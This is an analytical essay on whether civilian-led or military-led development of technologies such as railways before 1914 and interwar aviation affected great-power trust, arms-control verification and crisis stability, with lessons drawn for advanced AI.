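# Civilian-led and military-led technology and great-power stability: the historical cases and advanced AI

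## What the question means and how the cases are judged

The question is whether great powers trust each other more, know more about each other and have calmer crises when a powerful technology is developed mainly by companies and civilian agencies or mainly by armed forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the reason to ask this now, but earlier technologies took both routes. The motor car, for example, began as a consumer product, and the atomic bomb as a secret weapons project. In both cases, rival states had to judge from outside how much of the new capacity their neighbours meant for war.

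Companies built most of today's AI. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, credits the private sector with most of the rapid development of AI and related technologies in the United States and its allies, and describes a Pentagon looking for ways to combine the results and transform its forces. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, report in *AI and International Security* that specialized models are already changing warfare and are becoming harder to distinguish from general-purpose models. A government that sees a rival buying compute, the chips and processing power that train and run AI models, can therefore tell that the rival will have more AI but learns very little about what the AI is for.

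Almost every technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) sets AI apart because AI both spreads widely and has destructive potential. In its account, railways spread widely but destroyed nothing, while nuclear technology could destroy a great deal but stayed under fairly secure government control. This understates the railways' role in war, since they carried armies, but the contrast does show the range of cases.

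### Who leads, and when

Civilian-led diffusion means the spread of a technology mainly through companies, universities and civilian agencies, which pay for it, control it and decide its first uses. In military-led diffusion, armed forces and intelligence agencies do the paying, controlling and deciding. Four tests settle which label fits:

- Who pays for the research and places the early orders?
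- Who controls the technology, in the sense of deciding who may have it and on what terms?
- Who uses it first on any scale?
- How secret is it?

The tests can give conflicting results. A private firm that builds a spy satellite under a classified contract looks civilian by the test of who employs the workers, but not by any other. Secrecy needs a separate test because it most directly affects what a rival knows. A navy that publishes its shipbuilding programme can leave foreigners better informed than a company that guards a trade secret.

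The answer can also change over a technology's life. Britain's Royal Air Force began using radar operationally with its fighters in 1940, during the Battle of Britain. Air traffic controllers, weather services and farms now rely on radar too, and the US Navy's Aegis missile-defence system has adopted commercial signal-processing equipment. The motor car began as a civilian invention, with Karl Benz's vehicle of 1885, and was later put to military use. British forces mounted machine guns on Ford Model Ts in the First World War, and from the late 1960s irregular armies used four-wheel-drive pickup trucks as cheap gun platforms. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of arms control, collects these histories.

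Montgomery sees the same kind of shift in whole families of technology. Defence research and purchasing drove many of the last century's enabling technologies, which speed up innovation across many fields, but the civilian sector drives them now. A technology should therefore be classed as civilian-led only for a stated period.

### Trust, transparency and crisis stability

Trust is a rival's confidence that the other side will keep its word and is not secretly preparing an attack. Transparency is how much a rival can learn about what the other side has and does. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking or mobilizing first during a confrontation.

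The idea of crisis stability comes mainly from Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that fear of a surprise attack can itself push a frightened state to attack. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, applies the term only to nuclear weapons: a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use them first because the other is about to. This comparison starts with railways, so it uses the wider definition in *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a University of Maryland paper, which covers any incentive to pre-empt or escalate. Acton's warning about method still applies: Cold War modellers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy and neglected emotion, bad advice and misperception, which they could not quantify.

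Transparency does not always increase trust. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a nuclear first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. According to Acton, this discovery helped prompt Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba.

Iraq in the 1990s is a different sort of failure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because their access could help Washington overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. Senior US officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman also point out that transparency can make trust unnecessary, because a state need not care whether its rival is honest if monitoring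 catches cheating at once. Civilian or military leadership of a technology may therefore help on one of these measures and hurt on another, and a single grade for each case would hide that.

States have two main tools for managing the problem. Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, either through its rivals' intelligence or through inspections. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of military exercises, reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons, and are usually voluntary.

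With AI, the stage that matters first is the present one, that of precursor AI. These are the systems that come before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that equals or beats people across a general range of important tasks, with some autonomy) or superintelligence, and their spread sets the habits and institutions that will be in place when the later systems arrive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps sees it in a long "pre-AGI zone" in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is the danger, because firms and governments cut corners to keep up. Karl Mueller adds that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack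 even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has a similar worry about what Washington or Beijing might do if either thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence. On any of these views, much depends on what the two governments can see of each other's AI before then.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms control is rare, and Coe and Vaynman put most of the blame on one trade-off. An agreement needs enough transparency to catch a cheat, but the same transparency can show an enemy where to aim. They model this as a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

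δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the rival detects a round of secret arming, λ is the chance that the round succeeds, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished. S is the value a deal preserves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and δ is the weight they give to the future. The left side is the chance of detection times the reward the cheat would lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The rival must usually watch more closely when the weapons offer a bigger gain or can be built more quickly.

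Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If the inspected state reveals too much, its rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum needed exceeds the maximum that is safe, there is no deal, however much both sides would save.

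Vaynman and Volpe set out to explain which technologies push the floor up and the ceiling down. They use two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is judged by physical features, by how far military and civilian versions follow separate development paths, by how armed forces deploy the technology, and by how quickly and cheaply someone can turn a civilian product to military use (convertibility). When distinguishability is low, a violation can be hidden in an ordinary-looking factory, so monitors need to inspect more thoroughly and at closer range to detect it.

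Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and by unit cost, and score the military and civilian sides separately. When integration is high, inspections reveal more than the host can safely disclose, so it will accept less inspection. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also learns how the country would build military drones in wartime, and perhaps how its best power systems work. An inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learns little about the host's other forces.

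The two properties combine into four expected outcomes.

| Military use easy to tell apart? | Spread of use | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Niche | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology, 1957–1970 |
| No | Wide | "Dead zone": states need close inspection and cannot afford it | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles |
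| No | Niche | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can accept inspectors | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
| Yes | Wide | Inspection exposes too much, but states can watch from outside or restrict access | 16 | Warships; aircraft; artillery |

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They identified 24 and split some of them where the technology changed character, which gave 29 episodes. They checked for omissions using the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. In the dead zone, where they also expect AI to fall, almost every arms control effort failed, including repeated superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons.

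However, the support is uneven. Vaynman and Volpe treat at least five of the 29 episodes as neutral. Limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes, for instance, came from victors dictating terms to the defeated, so the technology's effect is hard to isolate. The most favourable category holds only two episodes, and in both the main evidence comes from the same pair of superpowers. The scores also depend on judgement, because coders weigh several attributes to choose "high" or "low". Chemical technology, for example, counts as niche because its weapons had a narrow military role, although the civilian chemical industry is widespread.

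### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 are the clearest illustration. They capped the tonnage of the great naval powers' battleships and aircraft carriers and restricted the size and design of their destroyers, submarines and auxiliary ships, but neither treaty provided for inspection.

Navies and merchant fleets both used ships widely, so integration was high, and a foreign inspector in a dockyard might have seen much more than the hull in question. But battleships were easy to tell from freighters because they had large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines, and yards built them by a separate, bespoke process. They also took years to finish, typically in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns, and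 the French doubted that anyone could lay a keel without the world knowing. The Admiralty accepted that espionage could miss a small excess in tonnage, because a large one would show. In Coe and Vaynman's model, τ was high enough without inspections.

The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Civilians could become soldiers quickly and commercial factories could switch to military aircraft, so France insisted that any agreement include inspections. Britain refused because its war stocks had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty, and inspections would have shown the French how little it could do to honour that guarantee.

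The naval limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade. They also started a race to build "treaty cruisers", heavy ships of the maximum permitted size. Political change in Japan and Germany ended the system in the 1930s. The powers could see each other's battleships, but this did not give them a lasting reason to stop building them. A ship's purpose also cannot always be judged from its appearance. In both world wars navies disguised armed vessels as merchant ships to lure submarines, and Vaynman and Volpe note that China has more recently used civilian and commercial ships for apparently military ends.

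### What commercial origins should change

None of this is yet a theory of civilian versus military leadership. Vaynman and Volpe record whether each technology began in civilian or military hands and when it spread to the other sector, but origin is not one of their two main variables. Origin enters their argument through price, because commercial competition makes technologies cheaper, cheap technologies spread, and wide use makes it riskier to let inspectors in. Montgomery adds that developers store and move much of today's dual-use technology digitally, which makes its spread harder to stop.

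Together, these points suggest that a technology developed commercially may be harder to bring under inspection than a costly, isolated military one, even though the military technology may be more frightening.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection carries the fewest risks in a country where a free press already reports on military and economic affairs and civilian firms with no security role own the sites, and the most risks where the army owns them. By that reasoning, civilian leadership should make it easier for a country to admit inspectors.

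The disagreement comes down to whether the site also does military work. A factory that also supplies a missile programme has many more military secrets to lose than one that serves only consumers. Whether civilian and military work later mix probably matters more than which sector the technology began in. Openness on one side is also not enough to secure inspections. During the Cold War the United States pressed for them because it believed that its own open society put it at a disadvantage, but the more closed Soviet Union resisted.

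### Where the evidence is thin

The data on dual-use technology omit cases close to the centre of the question. Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only support weapons: components such as semiconductors, enablers such as electricity and the Global Positioning System (GPS), logistics such as railways, and the means of production. They include railcars only when they carry guns. The exclusion is fair because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. A quick coding also puts most of them, including railways, semiconductors and GPS, at low distinguishability and high integration, so adding them would have made the theory look stronger.

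But a comparison of civilian and military leadership has to include them. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, an instrument for commercial navigation that brought distant nations within reach of European navies. AI also often works inside other systems, so the same rule would exclude much of it from the data.

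There are also few cases, and people draw different lessons from the same case. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that researchers tend to see a warning in the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But the review also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who value such radical proposals because they widen the range of governance people can imagine.

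Politics and technology change at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1980–83 but reached agreement on the same class of weapon in talks that began in 1985. American negotiators had dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspection in favor of access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its military's objections protected bureaucratic waste more than real secrets. Vaynman, who counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement*, gives domestic upheaval a larger role. When a rival's politics become volatile, other states become less sure of what they believed about its intentions, and a closely monitored deal can become worth the risk.

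Another possible explanation is the kind of harm involved. *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that kinetic technologies, which do physical damage, have in some cases led to binding treaties, while worries about cyberwarfare have led to voluntary constraints and confidence-building measures. Montgomery expects many technology transfers to have little or no net effect on stability, and expects those that strengthen a defensive posture to improve it.

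### Five questions for every case

Railways, aviation, nuclear technology, chemicals and biotechnology, space and the internet have little in common, so the comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

1. **Who led?** The four tests of payment, control, first use and secrecy apply here, with dates, because leadership can pass from one side to the other.
2. **What could rivals see?** This covers what spies, satellites, traders and newspapers could learn, and how easily an observer could mistake civilian activity for military preparation or the reverse.
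3. **What did they agree?** The answer may be a binding limit, inspections, a confidence-building measure or nothing. Failed talks count as evidence, since their records often show what each government was afraid to reveal.
4. **What happened in crises?** The point is whether the technology gave leaders a reason to hurry, or gave them time and information. What they believed about it matters as much as what it could do.
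5. **What else explains the result?** The test is what would probably have happened anyway. The Soviet Union helped China towards a uranium bomb, for example, yet Montgomery cites an analysis suggesting that China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at about the same time.

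## Railways before the First World War

Railways began as a business, serving merchants and mine owners who wanted to move coal and goods. Armies took an interest later. Yet in July 1914, when Austria-Hungary confronted Serbia over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Austrian heir, generals in Vienna, Berlin, Paris and St Petersburg warned their governments not to fall even slightly behind in mobilizing, which meant loading troop trains. If a technology with commercial origins can make a crisis more dangerous, the effect should be visible in this case.

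### How a business entered the war plans

Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, traces the railway to carts in sixteenth-century mines and the steam locomotive to Richard Trevithick's engine of 1804. In Britain, private profit drove the system until 1870, and Casson, in *Public Service or Private Profit*, names state regulation as the only constraint on it.

French railways involved both the state and private companies from the start. State engineers planned a star of lines running out from Paris, which parliament approved in 1842, and private companies leased the lines. According to Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992), the politician Adolphe Thiers argued in the parliamentary debate for building one route first, from the Channel to the Mediterranean. He said it would keep trade out of German hands and move troops quickly. The deputies rejected his proposal, mostly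 because they wanted to spread the benefits of fast transport more evenly.

Friedrich List, a German economist, proposed moving armies by rail in the 1830s. Prussia sent troops by train to put down a rising in Kraków in 1846, and the French army used railways in its wars of the 1850s. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 turned railway-building into a race. Prussia had nine lines to the front and France had four. Zeng reports that the Prussians reached the border in 20 days instead of the expected 24, while French civil and military authorities obstructed each other and stations near the frontier fell into disorder. By 1913 France had 16 lines to the front and Germany 13, according to figures Zeng takes from Stevenson's *War by timetable* (1999).

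### Who paid for the strategic lines

After the defeat of 1870, French politicians debated nationalizing the railways and decided against it. Under the Freycinet Plan of the late 1870s, the state subsidized secondary lines instead. It also designated a network of nearly 8,000 kilometres that Mitchell calls a covert set of military connections. The surge in construction ended after the stock market crash of 1882, and the companies stayed private.

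Prussia went further and bought almost every line north of the river Main. The army benefited, but the state also had civil reasons, such as connecting East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom.

The military share of railway building is easiest to see in Russia, where much of the money was foreign. According to *The Franco-Russian Alliance and Russian Railways, 1891–1914* (1973), France wanted a counterweight to Germany, and Russia needed French capital because German policy had cut it off from its usual lenders in Berlin. By 1914 France had lent the Russian government and state-backed industry 10.5 billion francs, about four-fifths of Russia's foreign debt, according to Mental Floss. The loans covered far more than railways, but they included large sums for ten lines meant mainly to speed mobilization.

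French generals took a close interest in the results. At staff talks in 1912, Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, pressed the Russians to improve their strategic railways. His Russian counterpart promised to attack Germany with at least 800,000 men and to make the offensive felt after the fifteenth day.

By then the four tests of leadership gave different results. Civilians had used the trains first, and companies or civilian ministries still ran them in peacetime. But general staffs had a growing say over where new lines went, and in Russia so did an ally's general staff. Even the war brought only part of the Russian network under the army. About 23,500 kilometres of line, 30 per cent of the total, passed to a department under the general staff, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014).

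### What the neighbours could see

Railways are hard to hide. In August 1913, the Wairarapa Age, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *France and Russia* (1913) that a French military mission had reached St Petersburg to discuss adapting Russian railways for strategic purposes.

The Russian programme frightened German leaders, whose remarks Van Evera (1984) collects in *The Cult of the Offensive*. On 18 July 1914 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that within a few years Russia would have its strategic railways and its Baltic fleet and would crush Germany by weight of numbers. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany's position would be "untenable" once Russia had finished its lines in Poland. Because construction was public, Berlin could estimate the date after which a war would go worse for Germany. But it could not tell from the construction how Russia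 meant to use the railways, since a line that carries grain west can also carry infantry. This is consistent with Vaynman and Volpe's low score for distinguishability.

Trade did not produce much trust between France and Germany either. From about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany, because French manufacturers could not meet the demand and German manufacturers sold good engines cheaply. At least one member of the French government's technical committee saw the low prices as an attempt to cripple French industry.

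Merchants on both sides of the Vosges mountains, between France and German-held Alsace, lobbied for a new rail link and publicized nine possible routes on a postcard map. French military planners rejected all nine because any of them might give an invading army quick access to the fortress of Épinal. The planners proposed a tenth route that stayed on French soil, and the rail link stalled.

France and Germany did agree on the width of railway track. Conferences at Bern in 1882 and 1886 ended with a Swiss compromise that allowed a tolerance of 30 millimetres. This helped wagons cross borders, but it did not limit military lines or give either side information about the other's war plans.

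### July 1914

To mobilize, an army called up its reservists, sent them to their units and then carried the units to the frontier. Reserves could multiply an army's strength within two weeks, but the speed depended on the railways. French officers studying the Russian army in 1912 estimated that one army corps needed 128 to 142 trains. A double-track line carried 32 trains a day, so a single corps filled it for about four days. A single-track line carried only 8 to 16, so a corps needed at least eight days. Russia had too few lines to its western frontier, so several corps had to share each one, and the officers expected the whole concentration of troops to take three to four weeks. Staffs therefore had to fix the order of trains long in advance, and a change halfway through could block a line for all the trains behind.

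Germany's war plan exploited Russia's slow mobilization by leaving few troops in the east and sending most of the army against France, hoping to win there before Russia was ready. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Any Russian head start reduced the time Germany had to do this. The plan also required German troops to seize Liège, a Belgian railway junction, with its tunnels and bridges intact, before the Belgians could prepare its defence. For Germany, mobilizing and attacking were therefore a single operation. The planners kept the plan to seize Liège so secret that Bethmann did not know of it.

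Russia and France began preparing early and tried to conceal it. Van Evera reconstructs how long Berlin took to find out.

| Secret step | Start | German discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Russian preliminary measures | 25–26 July | First reports early on 26 July, firm conclusion on the afternoon of 27 July |
| French preliminary measures | 25 July | Roughly two days behind |
| Russian general mobilization | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Rumours late that night, reliable confirmation at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

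He calculates that a state could gain two to four days at most by going first. Many leaders thought this was a large advantage. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, urged Austria on 30 July to mobilize because every hour of delay made things worse. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was calmer and at one point thought Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner.

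The Russians had particular reason to worry about a secret mobilization, because their intelligence had missed Austria's mobilization in Galicia, on the Russian border, in 1912. They also hoped to mobilize undetected themselves. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, seems to have believed that Russia could mobilize without Germany hearing of it at once, but the German ambassador came to the ministry with one of the red posters that announced the call-up.

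Railways were among the technologies most easily converted from civilian to military use, and civilian ownership did not slow mobilization. As the orders went out on 30 July, Russian rail companies cleared freight from their boxcars and prepared passenger carriages for soldiers, according to HistoryNet.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

In *War by Timetable*, Taylor (1969) called the war "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* summarizes the reasoning that once a plan was in motion, stopping it would unravel the whole process and waste an opportunity that might not come again.

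Two episodes support Taylor. On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilize only against Austria, as a limited warning. Its generals then told the civilians that they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt the timetables for the German frontier. That left the civilians to choose between full mobilization and retreat. In Berlin, the Kaiser asked whether the army could go only east, and Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions.

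Van Evera blames the beliefs of the people who wrote the timetables. He describes a "cult of the offensive", the conviction, common across Europe before 1914, that attackers had the advantage and would win quickly. In fact railways helped defenders, as did machine guns and barbed wire. He argues that generals who understood this would have prepared flexible plans for one frontier at a time. Germany once had something close to that under Moltke's uncle, chief of staff until 1888, who planned a limited offensive against Russia and a defensive stand against France. His armies also depended on trains, which is a serious difficulty for Taylor's argument. Jack Snyder, who studied French, German and Russian war planning in the same years, also traced the offensive plans to biases in the planning.

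Van Evera also suspects that the Russian generals thought a partial mobilization unwise and so exaggerated the trouble it would cause. Germany apparently decided to attack when it heard of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one, so a more flexible Russian timetable might have changed nothing. Van Evera's evidence about motives is mostly indirect, and he concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure" pre-emptive.

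Later research undercuts part of his case. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knew that it would probably be long, and were not attacking out of fear that their enemies would move first. The younger Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. If Lieber is right, Germany's leaders used the railways to carry out a decision they had already made. But his argument is about Germany, and much of the evidence of haste and concealment comes from Russia and France.

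Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree in *New Light on 1914* about how much mobilization mattered. Marc Trachtenberg calls it "largely correct" that Russian mobilization cut short a political process that would normally have ended in a settlement. He adds that the process existed only because mobilization had made war seem likely. Bethmann, the German chancellor, did not press Vienna to accept a negotiated solution until 3 a.m. on 30 July, after he had learned of Russia's partial mobilization. The military measures led Germany to consider a compromise but also left no time to reach it. Trachtenberg also thinks the Russians knew the risk when they approved their first measures on 24 and 25 July, because otherwise they would not have needed to hide them. Dale Copeland replies that the order of mobilizations is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement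 on offer.

Taylor's claim is too strong, because governments chose to start the trains and most of them understood what might follow. But railways did make a lead of a few days look valuable, and detecting a rival's mobilization could take a day or two. This weakened crisis stability by giving frightened governments a reason to move first. Although the trains favoured the defence, leaders acted on their belief that a short lead mattered.

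Railways may have done more harm by making states fear that they would fall behind over several years. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense" Germany had fought a preventive war, because the soldiers had told him that it could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Some historians deny that he thought this way at the time. Railways were only part of the worry, since Russia also planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent. In the exchange in Jervis and colleagues, Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. His criticism is fair, and it shows that they could learn little about Russia's intentions from the railways they could see.

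The railways' commercial origins did not prevent any of this, but they were not its only cause. The Russian lines that most alarmed Bethmann were strategic lines of the kind French generals had urged Russia to improve. French planners also blocked the line that merchants wanted through the Vosges.

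## Civil aviation and air forces

Armies were among the first customers for aeroplanes and airlines came later, whereas railways developed in the opposite order. The Wright brothers, who first flew in 1903, tried to sell their machine to governments before any commercial market existed, and the US Army ordered one in 1908. Italian airmen were dropping bombs in Libya by 1911. In the First World War the two sides built well over 100,000 aircraft, although *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) gives them only a minor part in deciding the outcome.

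By the four tests of leadership, aviation was military-led until 1918 and mixed afterwards. The daily London-Paris service that opened in August 1919 used converted wartime bombers, and most European airlines needed subsidies to survive. Some officers welcomed this mix. P.R.C. Groves, a British brigadier-general, argued in 1922 for subsidizing airlines in peacetime so that they could serve as a huge bomber fleet in war. He argued that this would cost less than enlarging the Royal Air Force (RAF).

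Under the *Convention relative à la navigation aérienne internationale*, signed in Paris in 1919, member states exchanged copies of new aircraft registrations every month. A government could therefore tell roughly how many airliners its neighbour had, but not what the neighbour would do with them in a war.

### An airline in place of an air force

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have any military or naval air force. Article 201, as summarized in IRSEM's *28 juin 1919 traite de versailles* (2025), also banned the manufacture and import of aircraft and parts. Correll's *The Semi-Secret Birth of the Luftwaffe* (2014) reports that the Allies appointed 450 air inspectors, who certified in 1922 that Germany had disarmed in the air. German firms could then build civil aircraft, within tight limits on size, speed and payload.

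The limits lasted four years. They formally applied to every aircraft operating in Germany, and Germany threatened to enforce them against British and French airliners. The Allies gave way in May 1926, when Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Germany signed the *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926). Britain and France apparently wanted to fly to Germany more than they wanted to keep the limits, so the commercial value of air routes worked against arms control.

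Germany's new national airline, later called Lufthansa, began flying the same year. By 1928 it flew more miles and carried more passengers than all other European companies combined, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. In DW's *Lufthansa and the role of big business in the Holocaust* (2026), the historian Lutz Budrass calls the airline a front for Nazi rearmament. In 1933 Hermann Göring made one of its directors, Erhard Milch, state secretary of what became the air ministry.

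The German army ran a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1924 to 1933. It bought 50 Dutch fighters for the base by routing the order through Argentina, and the airmen got their mail through a post office box in Berlin. In Germany, the army paid for flying schools from a secret budget.

By 1932 Germany's hidden air force had 550 pilots and 228 aeroplanes, fewer than 40 of them military by Correll's count. Civil aviation had mainly preserved the pilots, designers and factories needed to build an air force. Willy Messerschmitt worked out key elements of the Bf 109 fighter on a sports and touring aircraft. German factories built 36 aircraft in 1932 and 5,606 in 1937.

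Germany's rivals knew about some of its violations. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, reports that French intelligence knew German pilots were training in the Soviet Union, and that French delegates repeatedly threatened to publish a dossier of violations. Ordinary-looking trade was harder to judge. *Time* reported in the 1930s that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines and had replied curtly when France suggested that they could easily power bombers.

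After Hitler announced the Luftwaffe's existence in March 1935, Germany switched from hiding its air strength to exaggerating it. Hitler told British visitors that the Luftwaffe already matched the RAF, but he was counting unarmed trainers as combat aircraft. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, two fighter squadrons changed their markings at each airfield to look more numerous. Hitler used the Luftwaffe's inflated reputation to extract concessions.

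### The plan to take airliners away from governments

Cutting air forces would have made airliners more useful for war. If every state scrapped its bombers, the state with the most airliners would have the largest improvised bomber fleet. Groves had warned that Britain's airlines were weak compared with their continental rivals. Many people in Britain also believed that a "knock-out blow", a mass air attack on cities, would force a government to surrender within days or weeks.

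On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Holman points out that in a much less well-known part of the speech, Baldwin spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

France had already proposed something similar at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) starts from the premise that fitting weapons to a civil machine was enough to make it a military one. Its plan worked as follows:

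- International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the globe, would control all transport aircraft above a certain weight.
- International companies would fly the aircraft under the unions' supervision, with pilots from all the member states.
- Governments would allow only smaller aircraft in national civil fleets.
- The League of Nations could requisition the unions' aircraft for use against an aggressor.

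The French left the weight limit blank. They also conceded that weight might not be a good enough test and that the rules might have to restrict engine power as well.

British internationalists went further, proposing that the League take over bombers as well as large airliners, and run its own air force and airline (Zaidi 2021, *Technological Internationalism*). In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar and campaigner, designed a League force of 1,000 aircraft costing up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe spent on national air forces. Its bases would be in small countries so that no powerful government could seize them. It would fly only fighters, because it would face only converted airliners.

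Another British committee proposed a single company, World Airways, with no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. The public would buy shares at post offices. The company would not be allowed to insure its aircraft against war, so that ordinary shareholders would lose money if one broke out.

None of this happened, for reasons that were as much political as technical. In February 1933 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that his country's geography made the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable, according to a press report, *Regulation of Aviation*. That April the United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina jointly rejected international control outside Europe. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, named the four countries in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1934), and added that, without a practical scheme, the other governments had not agreed on the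 principle either.

Britain was divided. Anthony Eden argued at Geneva for international control, but the government had ignored the original French plan and wanted to keep "police bombing", the use of aircraft against unrest in the empire. The Air Ministry relied mainly on this imperial role to argue against a bombing ban, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*. The Air League, a lobby group, told members of Parliament that internationalizing the airlines would endanger the country. Noel Baker later called lobbying by air interests a principal cause of the failure. Patrick Kyba, cited in the same book, thought organized pressure against disarmament was slight.

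The French may not have been serious about their plan. Davies quotes Louis Aubert, one of its designers, admitting in private that its central idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal" except as a tactic. Davies nevertheless argues that France conceded more during the conference than any other great power.

Germany wanted equal rights in armaments. It walked out of the conference in July 1932, returned, and left for good under Hitler in October 1933. The conference adjourned in June 1934. A year later Eden told Parliament that pressing for new talks on the air plan would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935).

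Even a working scheme might not have calmed crises. The pacifist Helena Swanwick warned that a government expecting the League to rule against it would have a reason to attack first. Other states could also suspect Britain's motives. Zaidi (2021) argues in *The Shape of Things to Come* that the British proposals reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and the country's strength in the air and in science, as well as fear of bombing.

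The delegates were right that airliners could become bombers, but they probably worried too much about the airliners themselves. In July 1936, 20 repainted Lufthansa Ju 52s carried General Franco's troops from North Africa to Spain, and the Germans then refitted them as bombers. But specialized aircraft soon joined the war, including the He 111, which German designers had disguised as an airliner in the early 1930s rather than converted from one.

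Vaynman and Volpe's high distinguishability score for aircraft fits the purpose-built bombers of the late 1930s better than the aircraft of 1932. The French plan would also have failed to restrict factories and engineers, which mattered most in Germany's case. It shared out orders for new airliners among the member states, so every country with an aircraft industry would have kept both.

### What the Chicago Convention left out

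The idea of international control revived during the Second World War. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces it into the failed post-war plans for controlling atomic energy. The result for civil aviation was more modest. According to ICAO's *History*, American studies in 1943 confirmed the belief that countries would have to tackle post-war air transport together. Delegates met in Chicago in November 1944.

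The arguments there were largely commercial. Britain wanted a powerful international body, partly to hold back American airlines, while American officials and companies wanted light regulation and freedom of the air (Zaidi 2021, *Wings for Peace*).

The Chicago Convention of December 1944 avoided the two hardest subjects, commercial routes and military aircraft. It left most decisions about who could fly which routes to later deals between governments, and it covered only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services, but bars them from flying over another country without permission.

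That test depends on how a government uses an aircraft, not on how it looks or how easily someone could convert it. A civil airliner can become a state aircraft if the air force charters it to carry troops. The delegates at Geneva had tried to find a weight or engine size that separated harmless aircraft from dangerous ones. The delegates at Chicago did not need such a threshold because they were not trying to limit anyone's air force. The convention forbids governments to use civil aviation for purposes that conflict with its aims, but it set up no inspectors to look for converted airliners.

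The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Rivals had three practical reasons to cooperate through it.

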